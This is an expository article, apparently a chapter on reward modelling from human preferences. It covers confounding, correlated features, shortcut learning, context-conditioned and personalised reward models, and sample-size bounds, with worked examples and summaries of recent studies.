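Matched cases have the original human labels and mismatched ones have labels from GPT-3.5, so raising the match also removes GPT-3.5's labels from the training data. Some of the errors at a 100% match may come from this change. GPT-3.5's labels don't seem much harder to predict in themselves, since the base model trained on equal amounts of both kinds of case scored 60.0% on mismatched cases and 60.9% on matched ones.

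The experiment is also easier than the real problem because it had only two objectives, and the models knew which one applied to every comparison. Real users have many purposes, and developers usually don't know them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this, and their method can't handle a confounder that nobody has recorded. On the other hand, they trained only small networks on frozen embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether training the whole language model would produce features that carry over better or fit the accidental patterns more closely.

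### When two good qualities come together

Confounding isn't the only way for a model to learn the wrong reason for a choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a second experiment in which everyone had the same preferences, but two features of the answers tended to occur together. They used UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, each from 0 to 5, and generated labels from the reward

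r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × following instructions.

The answer with the higher reward always won, and ties were broken at random. The reward models received the texts and the labels but not the two scores.

Suppose answer A is 2 points more truthful than B and 1 point better at following instructions. A wins whatever positive weights a model gives the two features, so we can't learn the weights from this pair. Now suppose A is still 2 points more truthful but 1 point worse at following instructions. The true weights are 0.25 for truthfulness and 0.75 for following instructions, so A's reward relative to B's is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and B wins. A model that weighted the features equally would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and wrongly pick A, and only pairs like this one, where each answer is better on one feature, can correct it.

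The earlier formula for their share, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, has a geometric explanation. Each pair can be plotted as a point, with the difference in truthfulness on one axis and the difference in following instructions on the other. With no correlation, the points form a round cloud, and the two quadrants where the features disagree take up 90° each, or half of the circle together. With a correlation of 0.9, the cloud is a narrow ellipse. Stretching it until it is round squeezes these two quadrants to about 26° each, or 14% of the circle together.

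Each training set had 15,000 comparisons. The shifted test consisted entirely of pairs where the features disagreed.

| Correlation in training | Informative pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives only about 2,150 informative pairs out of 15,000, compared with 7,500 when there is no correlation. These are estimates, because the formula assumes the scores follow bell curves and the real scores run from 0 to 5. Accuracy on similar data hardly changed, because most pairs in that data don't depend on the weights.

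Even with no correlation, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on the shifted data. Pairs where the features favor different responses are often close calls, so they are harder for any model. The correlation accounts for a further drop of 6.7 points.

More data from the same source would eventually solve this problem, since every training set contained some informative pairs, but no amount would solve the problem in the first experiment at a 100% match. A developer who sees a model fail on unusual cases therefore needs to know whether such cases are rare in the training data or missing from it.

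### Shortcuts

The bias towards length can arise in the same way, since complete answers are usually long. Researchers use the word *shortcut* for a feature like length, which is easy to detect and correlates with people's choices in the training data but isn't the reason for them.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how far shortcuts can mislead a reward model. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the standard way and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty. The model scored 91.3% on easy pairs but only 41.3% on hard ones, where surface features such as formatting point to the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model was following the misleading features.

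Their remedy is to change the winning answer's formatting, wordiness or tone during training while keeping its content the same. If the edit greatly changes the gap between the two scores, the model is probably relying on those features, and that pair gets less weight. This raised accuracy on hard pairs to 50.0% and left easy pairs almost unchanged at 91.1%. The weights have to be updated as the model learns, because accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5% when the researchers calculated them only once, before training. The method also depends on rules for which edits leave the content alone, so it suits bullet points better than medical jargon, since the jargon may be part of what an expert wants.

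Some shortcuts come from how researchers built the dataset. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* looked for them by training the same reward model 25 times, each time leaving out some of the people. The researchers compared how well the model predicted a person's choice with and without that person in the training data. If the model gives a choice a probability of 0.9 when the person is included and 0.3 when they aren't, it has memorised the choice instead of learning a rule that predicts it.

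In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* found that the reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models. Most of these were models people liked, so this was a reasonable guess on average. It failed when a usually popular model gave the worse answer, and the reward models had to memorise those cases one by one. Similarly, they generally favoured answers that did what the user asked, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

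All the answers in Community Alignment came from one language model, so that shortcut wasn't available. There the reward models did much worse on new choices by people who had at most finished secondary school. The researchers found no clear difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised a pattern connected with recruitment. However, education and recruitment wave almost coincide in these data, so it is hard to tell which matters, just as it was hard to separate expertise from topic.

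These results are associations, and they come mainly from a small model with 1 billion parameters that the researchers deliberately trained past the point of best accuracy. A partial repeat with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The findings still give a reason to distrust tests on data from the same source, where the same language models and recruitment methods appear again.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained large reward models on labels from a smaller one, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One large model, trained with a method designed to improve transfer, beat the smaller model by 0.33 points on new data from the source it was trained on, but did 2.61 points worse than the smaller model on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and annotators, so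 the result doesn't show which of these differences caused the failure.

### Giving people questions they didn't write

Assigning prompts at random prevents confounding, and assigning even some of them at random would help. If two types of prompt were equally common and a developer assigned a fifth of all prompts at random, about half of that fifth would go to people who would have asked the other type. About 10% of the data would then be mismatched, the amount that helped the adversarial model so much in the experiment.

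Randomising the answers is much more common, but it solves a different problem. The comparison website LM Arena pairs models at random (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026), so users can't choose which models' answers they see. But users still write their own prompts, so experts ask most of the specialised ones. Community Alignment comes a little closer to addressing this, since people received a ready-made opening prompt in about 2% of conversations.

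When prompts are assigned at random, someone with no medical training may be asked to compare two answers about a drug interaction. They may not care which is better, and may pick one just to finish the task. Even a careful choice shows what people in general would choose if given the question. The patient with the hospital letter has a reason to ask it, and may want something different. To predict that patient's choice, the developer would do better to recruit patients.

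### Asking people for their reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people to explain their choices. An expert might write "I need the exact dose for a prescription", which reveals a purpose that the choice alone doesn't. An explanation like "It was more detailed" would be less useful, because it describes the answer without showing whether other people would want the detail.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested the use of reasons in preference learning with a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Each training comparison came with the reason "the cube is larger". The larger cube always had the same colour within each training task, so a model could succeed by learning the colour. They swapped the colours for the test.

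The method turns the reason into a direction in the same space as the model's encoding of the robot's movements. It then splits each encoding into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. For example, if the encoding is (3, 4) and the reason points along (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). In the more successful version, training pushes the model to predict the preference from the first part alone, and to make the second part's contribution equal for both options.

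With two tasks in training, this raised accuracy on picking up the right cube after the swap from 60% to 82%. When the model worked from camera images, accuracy rose from 17% to 71%. In the first setting, accuracy still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, but it reached only 62% when the reasons were added as a further training signal without splitting the encoding. The gains were uneven, and with four tasks, accuracy on pulling the cube fell from 91% to 86%.

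A computer generated these reasons, and they were always true. People's reasons are less reliable. Some workers, for example, praised answers they had rejected. Wu also cites an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. A model that treated their stated reasons as the cause of their choices would have learned to reward differences that didn't exist.

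### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can avoid relying on people's explanations by showing them two answers that differ in only one feature. For example, two answers about a drug could give the same facts in the same order, one in technical terms and the other in plain words. If experts and non-experts judged such pairs on both specialised and everyday questions, their choices would fill all four cells of the table at the start of this section. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend balancing the pairs across groups of users in this way, and concentrating on the features for which the model's uncertainty is highest.

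It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. For example, a plain-language version of a technical answer is usually longer, because it has to explain terms like "myocardial infarction". In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and they accept that other features may change too. To counteract this, they also placed pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties, since a longer answer shouldn't win when neither is relevant. Together, the two kinds of pair improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%.

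In this method, a language model also chose which features ought to matter, and the labels depended on whether the rewrite was meant to be better or worse. That is reasonable for accuracy, which nearly everyone wants, but for technical language it would assume the answer to the question the developer is trying to settle. The developer would have to ask experts and patients which version in each rewritten pair they prefer.

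## Does telling the model the context make it hold for more people?

A patient who pastes a sentence from a hospital letter into a chatbot could add "I'm not a doctor". A reward model that used such information could score a plain answer higher for the patient and a technical one higher for an expert. Pitis and colleagues propose first determining the *context*, such as who is asking or what they need the answer for, and then predicting which answer is better in that context. The context can come from the user, another model's guess, or the developer, who can put it in the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation).

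A standard reward model infers the context and scores the response in a single step. If annotators assume that most people who ask about drugs are patients, that assumption becomes part of the scores, and nobody can inspect or change it. Separating the steps also lets a developer choose how to combine the contexts, for example by averaging utilities, instead of getting a Borda count by default.

### Preferences that depend on the facts

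Pitis and colleagues start from a distinction in moral philosophy. The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, called a person's value judgement *basic* if no conceivable change in the facts they assume would make them revise it, and *non-basic* otherwise. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes one of Sen's examples, in which someone believes that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. If they would no longer think so if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, their judgement is non-basic.

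Most preferences between chatbot answers are non-basic. Ruth wanted the short answer about her tap because her floor was wet. Even the preference for the correct name of the South African president can reverse if the person asking is writing a quiz and needs plausible wrong answers.

Sen also noticed that we can sometimes show that a judgement is non-basic, but never that it is basic. We can show that it is non-basic by finding one circumstance that changes it, but nobody can consider every circumstance that might. So a developer can't be sure that a description of the context is complete. Even if it records each user's profession, purpose and available time, some users' choices may depend on something else.

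Sen's definition is about facts, but Pitis and colleagues also count a statement of what someone values, such as a wish for a formal tone, as context. The difference matters because Ruth and Owen could agree on every fact and still have different tastes, so more facts about the tap wouldn't help a model tell them apart.

### Two sources of error

Suppose that someone who may be a doctor or a patient asks a chatbot what a drug does. Let Δ_z be how much higher the technical answer scores than the plain one in context z, and let p_z be the probability of that context given the prompt. Averaged over everyone who asks, the gap is

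Δ = Σ_z p_z Δ_z.

The model has its own estimates of these quantities, marked with a hat, and calculates Δ̂ = Σ_z p̂_z Δ̂_z. Adding and subtracting Σ_z p_z Δ̂_z splits its error into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p_z (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ_z Δ̂_z (p_z − p̂_z).

The size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its terms added together, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p_z |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p_z − p̂_z|.

The total error is at most the error within contexts plus the error in inferring the context. The error within contexts is an average weighted by how common each context is. A wrong probability for a context adds more to the inference error when the model's gap in that context is large.

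In this example, the model is roughly right about what doctors and patients want but wrong about how many of each are asking.

| | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| True share of people asking | 20% | 80% |
| Model's estimate of the share | 50% | 50% |
| True gap in favour of the technical answer | 2 | −1 |
| Model's estimate of the gap | 1.5 | −0.8 |

The true average gap is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so the plain answer is better on average. The model estimates this gap as 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.35, an error of 0.75, and picks the technical answer. The bound on the error is 0.95, of which 0.26 comes from errors within contexts (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) and 0.69 from inferring the context (1.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3).

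If users said whether they were doctors, the second part would disappear. The model's gap has the right sign in both contexts, so doctors would get the technical answer and patients would get the plain one. A model with a single score would give everyone the plain answer even if it made no errors, because the best average is still −0.4.

Telling the model who is asking would not remove the first part of the error, because it doesn't correct a mistake about what such people prefer. As with the transport formula, the model holds for the doctors who use the chatbot only if they want what the doctors who supplied the labels wanted.

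A developer can shift error between inferring the context and predicting the preference by choosing broader or narrower contexts. A broad context such as "medical professional" is easy to find out but leaves a lot open about what the person prefers. A narrower one, such as "a doctor who needs the dose within a minute", makes the preference easy to predict, but few users will state it. With no context, all of the error is in the prediction. If the context is "the technical answer is the better one", prediction is trivial, but inferring the context requires already knowing which answer is better.

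Pitis and colleagues conjecture that there is a smooth trade-off between these extremes, and that some contexts in the middle would be useful for many questions. If there are also fewer contexts than possible answers, it may be cheaper to pay annotators to describe the context than to have them compare more answers to ambiguous prompts. The bound doesn't prove any of this, because it holds for every choice of contexts, including useless ones, and can be loose. For example, if the gap were 2 in every context, guessing the wrong context would do no harm, but the second part of the bound would still be positive.

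### A dataset in which every preference reverses

The method is useful only if models can do the second step. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two contexts that favour opposite answers, so a model that ignores the context can get only about half of the items right. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The context is either a *criterion*, such as considering the economic impact on the food industry, or a *scenario*, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

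GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and answers, then screened out unclear cases. This left 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, each with two contexts. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 criteria items and 100 scenario items from the test set without seeing the labels, and agreed with GPT-4 on 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the training items and some general preference data.

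| Model | No context | With the criterion | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before fine-tuning | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| 7B reward model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The fine-tuned model scored 51.1% without the criterion and 98.5% with it. Most of that gain came from the criterion, since the same model reached 86.7% with the criterion before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mattered more for scenarios, where the model has to work out what the person would value.

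The 98.5% score mostly measures reading comprehension. Someone who knows that the essay should cover economic impact only has to find the answer that covers it, and Pitis and colleagues accept that their screening made the items rather easy. The fine-tuned model was also trained on items of the same kind. Multifaceted Bench, made by another team, is a better test of whether the skill carries over. Fine-tuning raised accuracy with context on that benchmark from 67.9% to 78.7%.

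### Contexts that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts that should have reversed the models' choices. They took 1,000 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) and added an instruction that the user wanted bad examples, so poor answers should get higher ratings. Without this instruction, UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, agreed with the visitors 77.1% of the time. With it, the model still agreed 71.9% of the time, although reversing all of its choices would have cut agreement to 22.9%.

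Another instruction called for random ratings, which should have given about 50% agreement. UltraRM agreed with the visitors 71.8% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, at 49.8% for random ratings and 39.3% for bad examples. The fine-tuned model scored 53.5% and 51.8%, so it had stopped following the visitors' preferences but hadn't learned to reverse them. People rarely ask for bad answers, and a model may handle ordinary requests better. Still, a developer can't assume that a model uses a context just because it's in the prompt.

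The same visitors' choices provide the best evidence in this work about real people. The visitors had not described what they wanted, so GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers. With this context, the fine-tuned model's agreement with the visitors rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the visitor had chosen, the context it wrote raised agreement to 90.9%. That context could reveal the visitor's choice, so 90.9% isn't a fair prediction score. Still, the comparison suggests that a short description can hold a lot of useful information, and that the prompt alone isn't enough to work out what it should contain.

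### Profiles of people who don't exist

A criterion applies to one question, whereas a profile of the user could apply to all of them. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five profiles, which they made as follows:

1. They took 20 sets of 20 items from the training data and picked the preferred answer in each item at random.
2. GPT-4 wrote a profile of a user who might have made each set of choices.
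3. GPT-4 played each of the 20 users on 40 new items, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The researchers dropped four profiles for which its choices in the two orders agreed less than 80% of the time.
4. From the other 16, they selected five that disagreed with one another often enough.
5. GPT-4 played these five users again to label the test set.

They then gave the fine-tuned reward model no profile, the user's actual profile, or one that GPT-4 had inferred from 32 of the user's choices.

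| | No profile | Profile inferred from 32 choices | Actual profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 64.9% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| User 2 | 78.0% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| User 3 | 31.3% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| User 4 | 37.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| User 5 | 53.0% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

On average, a profile inferred from 32 choices gave 85% of the improvement that the actual profile did. Even two choices raised the average to 63.7%. The benefit varied a lot between users because the model's default preferences suited user 2 but conflicted with those of users 3 and 4.

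None of this shows transfer between real people. GPT-4 generated the five users, chose answers for them, and wrote the inferred profiles. Apart from GPT-4's biases, the actual profile contained everything about the user that could affect the labels. A real person's choices also depend on things nobody has written down. The researchers could also drop users whose choices changed with the order of the answers, but a developer has to serve such people.

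The results fit the conjecture about broad and narrow contexts. The fine-tuned model scored 98.5% with a criterion, 96.2% with a scenario and 80.3% with a single profile used for every question. But it was trained on criteria and scenarios but not profiles, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tests since 2024

Newer work confirms that a generally better reward model doesn't make up for missing context. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on a benchmark of mostly factual tasks. On everyday subjective questions with no stated criteria, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%.

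*RMGAP*, the 2026 benchmark with the two definitions of armed robbery, puts the context in the prompt. Language models wrote its answers, which vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. The benchmark has 1,097 questions with four answers each, and the prompt for each answer has three wordings, which makes 13,164 prompts.

The best of 24 reward models at choosing between two answers, which has 8 billion parameters, was correct 69.97% of the time. Picking the right answer out of four was harder. The best model at that task, a general one with 235 billion parameters, was correct 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

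These scores aren't directly comparable with the 98.5%, since *RMGAP* has different items and the models hadn't trained on them. The benchmark covers only style, and only in English. A language model labeled which answer suited which prompt, and people checked a random fifth of the items, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion. The largest models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and stronger ones may do better. But size alone helped little, as Qwen3-235B beat the best small general model by only three points on pairs.

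One source of error is a model's default preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) recorded which answer each model preferred without a stated criterion, then compared its accuracy when the criterion agreed with that preference and when it conflicted. Accuracy was 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion conflicted. So a model is more likely to choose the wrong answer for a person who wants something different from its default, even after that person states what they want.

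When a profile is long, the model also has to find the relevant part. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, built profiles from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral and cultural beliefs. Each profile had about 200 statements about the person's values and four about the style they liked. The best models picked the right answer less than 75% of the time with the full profile, and over 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. The 99% is partly due to selection, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right when given just the relevant statements, but the lower accuracy with full profiles still shows how much the irrelevant statements hurt.

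When one answer matched the person's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points on average. Without a profile of the person, they leaned towards secular answers. So a religious user who likes warm, simple language might get answers in that style that don't fit their values.

Adding users' histories in raw form made standard reward models less accurate on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), so the main test left them out. Each pair in the test has one answer that meets a user's particular requirements and one that avoids them. The best model scored 75.94% without any information about the user, which is possible because what one person wants often overlaps with what most people want. Human raters also gave the answers that avoided the requirements somewhat lower marks for general helpfulness, about 4.4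 out of 5 compared with 4.9.

Developers can also use a person's past choices as the context. To test whether models learn from these choices, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels, so that the answers a user had chosen appeared as rejected and the rejected ones as chosen. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite tastes, yet 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did make some use of the history, since on one dataset a model's training accuracy was 48% without it and 97% with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that models use clues such as which questions the user had asked before. If so, this is another shortcut, and it would fail for a new user who asks similar questions but wants different answers.

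Even a plainly stated preference may not apply every time. Ruth might tell a chatbot that she likes short answers, then ask which of her medicines she can't take together. A short answer that leaves one out could hurt her. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case but not the other. In Sen's terms, "I like short answers" is a non-basic judgement, and a model that treats it as basic will apply it too widely.

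### When the context is unknown or private

In most of these tests, the model receives a correct description. Wang and colleagues note that real users often don't provide one. Users also may not know which facts matter. For example, a student who asks the college chatbot about paying for a degree may not mention their family's income because they have never heard of the Pell Grant.

The chatbot could ask the student one question about income, which would settle whether to mention the grant and would probably be worth the student's time. But answering such questions before every recipe would be tiresome. A chatbot can also cover both cases without asking, for example by mentioning the grant and explaining who qualifies. Richer students would then read a sentence they didn't need, and this approach works only when there are few contexts to cover.

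The student may also prefer not to say. Income, illness and religion can change which answer is best, but they are among the things people most want to keep private. Ghate and colleagues argue that systems that build profiles should get explicit permission, explain how they use the data, and let people inspect or delete their profiles. They also warn that a model that adapts well to people's values could be used to push them towards an ideology.

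The developer has another problem if the people who withhold information are unusual in other ways. Suppose poorer students are less willing to state their income. A model that learns from students who stated theirs will have few labels from poor students, and if it treats those who left it out as average, it will be wrong most often for the students who need the grant. A developer who makes the profile optional to protect privacy should therefore check the predictions for people who leave it blank.

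### When a description replaces the person

An accurate profile can also mislead. In the earlier example of expert users, half of whom were doctors in a hurry, 65% chose the technical answer. A model given only the information that someone is an expert should predict a 65% chance that they will choose it. But a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will give the technical one to every expert, including the 35% who would choose the plain one. It treats that 35% as typical experts, which it didn't do before it had the context.

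A language model may not even have the 65% figure from data. If it receives only the word "doctor", it has to rely on what it has learned about doctors in general, which may be a stereotype. Demographic labels seem especially risky. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences between people's ratings in PRISM, so a profile that lists them may change the model's predictions much more than it should.

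Most of the tests above can't detect this problem. When GPT-4 plays a user, the correct label is GPT-4's prediction of what someone with that profile would choose, so a reward model with the same stereotypes scores well. Ghate and colleagues started from real people's survey answers but used a rule to decide which answer each person would prefer. They acknowledge that people's preferences depend on the situation and sometimes contradict their stated values. They also note that the survey leaves out many values, including Indigenous world views, so a profile based on it may omit what matters most to someone.

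A test with real people could separate the two possibilities. Doctors, for instance, could describe what they need in their own words and then compare pairs of answers. A developer would have the model predict each doctor's choices three times, using that doctor's own description, another doctor's description, and the word "doctor" alone. If the doctor's own description gives clearly better predictions than the other two, the model has learned something about the individual. If all three do equally well, it is using only the profession.

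## How well can a model predict a person it was not trained on?

A written profile can leave out what matters to a person or introduce a stereotype. A developer can instead ask a newcomer to make a few choices and infer their preferences from those. A few choices are far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so a *personalised reward model* learns mostly from other people's choices and estimates only a few numbers from the newcomer's.

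### Shared features and personal weights

In the most common design, the score of answer y to prompt x for person u is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ_u = φ₁(x, y)θ_u1 + … + φ_K(x, y)θ_uK.

The function φ turns the text into K feature scores, which are the same for everyone, and θ_u holds one person's K weights. The difference between two answers' scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual.

Suppose the features are brevity and explanation, and that the short answer about the dripping tap scores (2, 0) and the long one scores (0, 2). If Ruth's weights are 1 and 0.5, the short answer scores 2 for her and the long one scores 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that she picks the short one. If Owen's weights are 0.5 and 1, the model predicts the same chance that he picks the long one.

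A newcomer, Mina, compares four pairs like this one and picks the short answer three times. The developer keeps φ fixed and fits her two weights to these choices by logistic regression. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, so her weight on brevity is about 0.55 higher than her weight on explanation. Her choices can't determine either weight separately, because every pair traded brevity against explanation. To determine both weights, she would also have to compare answers that differ only in brevity.

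The developer fits φ and all the annotators' weights together, using labels that carry an anonymous code for each annotator, so nobody has to name the features. The codes seem to help the model learn features that predict individual choices. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, which had learned from pooled labels without these codes. For simulated people, this predicted choices no better than a single shared score.

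### What the models assume about newcomers

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an imaginary table of scores, with a row for every person and a column for every possible prompt and answer. It assumes the table has *low rank*, which means every row is a mixture of the same few rows. Film recommendation systems have long used this idea to guess what someone will like from a few ratings. Because there are too many possible texts to list as columns, LoRe uses a network to calculate the scores in those few shared rows from the text.

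LoRe predicts a newcomer's preferences with a weighted average of a few shared scoring functions, with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. If every function scores one answer above another, LoRe predicts that every newcomer will prefer that answer. Barreto and colleagues allow any weights, including negative ones, so their model can fit a newcomer who dislikes a feature that most annotators like. This also makes it easier to overfit to a few choices.

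Both methods give a newcomer one definite set of weights, whether the person has made two choices or fifty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called VRF, which describes each person by a bell curve instead. A network turns each of the newcomer's choices into a bell curve, and VRF combines these curves, giving narrow ones more weight. For example, if one choice gives a curve centered at 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives a curve centered at 3 with a variance of 4, the combined curve is centered at 1.4 with a variance of 0.8. The model then compares the combined curve with a few learned prototypes and gives the closest ones the most weight. The combined variance falls with every extra choice, even when the choices point in opposite directions. VRF can therefore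 understate its uncertainty about an inconsistent person, unless the network gives their individual choices wide curves.

In *in-context adaptation*, a transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives a newcomer's earlier choices as part of its input and predicts the next one, with no fitting for that person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple transformer can get some newcomers' probabilities wrong even after unlimited choices. It estimates a person's weights by multiplying an average of their choices by fixed numbers, but the average doesn't grow in proportion to the weights. If choosing a counts as 1 and choosing b as −1, a gap of 1 between the values the person places on a and b gives an average of 0.46, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. A multiplier that is right for the first gap would estimate the second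 as about 2.1 instead of 4.

Sun and colleagues go too far in concluding that choices alone are not enough to adapt to new people, because logistic regression can recover both gaps from the same choices. The theorem covers a single layer of a simplified transformer.

### Preferences that no annotator had

Suppose a blind newcomer uses a screen reader and dislikes answers with tables, because the software reads them out cell by cell. If no annotator cared about tables, none of the labels depended on them, so including tables in φ would not have helped the model predict the labels. The newcomer's choices may show that a feature is missing, since no set of weights will fit them well, but the developer can't add the feature by adjusting the weights.

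The developer can recover a newcomer's preferences only if the newcomer's weights are some combination of the annotators' weights. Having annotators who care about each feature isn't enough. If every annotator gave accuracy exactly twice as much weight as brevity, the developer could learn only that mixture from the labels, and the model couldn't fit a newcomer who cares only about brevity.

The missing feature may still be in the model's representation of the text. Bose and colleagues start from 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model produces for each answer, and some combination of these may well detect tables. But a newcomer's few choices can't determine 4,096 weights, so the developer would have to recruit people who use screen readers and retrain φ.

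A feature that annotators care about a great deal can also be missing because the answers never differ in it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If the language model writes only secular replies, we can't tell from anyone's choices which kind they prefer.

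Researchers had 21 language models each write four answers to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then had GPT-4o label pairs of answers as if it held a particular set of values, and trained chatbots on those labels. Chatbots trained on the original answers from the PRISM dataset expressed the chosen values hardly more often than before. Those trained on the more diverse answers beat the original chatbot on those values about 70% to 90% of the time. Because an AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment tests whether the answers vary enough to learn from, not how well a model predicts people.

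### Why one answer per person isn't enough

Suppose half the people in one population always choose answer a and the other half always choose b. In another population, nobody cares and everyone chooses by tossing a coin. If each person answers once, both populations split about 50–50. Asking everyone the same question again reveals the difference, because everyone in the first population repeats their answer but only about half of the second does.

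| | Chose a twice | Chose b twice | Chose each once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose a, half always b | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In general, let p be a person's chance of choosing a. One answer per person reveals only the average of p. Two answers also reveal how much p varies between people:

variance of p = (share who chose a twice) − (share of all answers that were a)².

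This is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the divided population and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the indifferent one.

The variance limits how much personalisation can help. Barreto and colleagues compare choosing an answer before and after learning who the user is. A model that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy at most max(E[p], 1 − E[p]) of people, where E means the average over people, while one that knows each person's p can satisfy E[max(p, 1 − p)]. These figures are 50% and 100% in the divided population, but both are 50% in the indifferent one, so information about a newcomer would not help there.

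A developer who asks each person the same question twice can learn that people differ, but not exactly how. Suppose half of the people choose option A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Or suppose 18% always choose A, 18% always choose option B, and the rest toss a coin. The best possible personalised model would be right 80% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second. Yet in both cases, 68% of people would give the same answer twice and 52% would give it three times. A fourth answer would separate the cases, since 41% would give the same answer every time in the first and 44% in the second, but the developer would need more than a thousand people to be confident of such a small difference.

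The second answer has to be independent of the first, and people who remember what they chose may repeat it. But people don't have to see the same question twice if the model's features are right. If Ruth picks the short answer about her tap and later the short answer about a recipe, both choices are evidence about how much weight she gives to brevity.

Even a second label from each person can help improve a model that serves everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a method that pairs each label with another from the same person and uses the pairs to correct approximately for disagreement between people.

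### How many people, and how many answers from each?

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its true average loss over everyone. With m people who each give n labels, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

W measures how much the loss varies across one person's choices, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. Only W is divided by n, so more labels from the same people can't remove the error that comes from B. Example values are W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

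| People | Labels from each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
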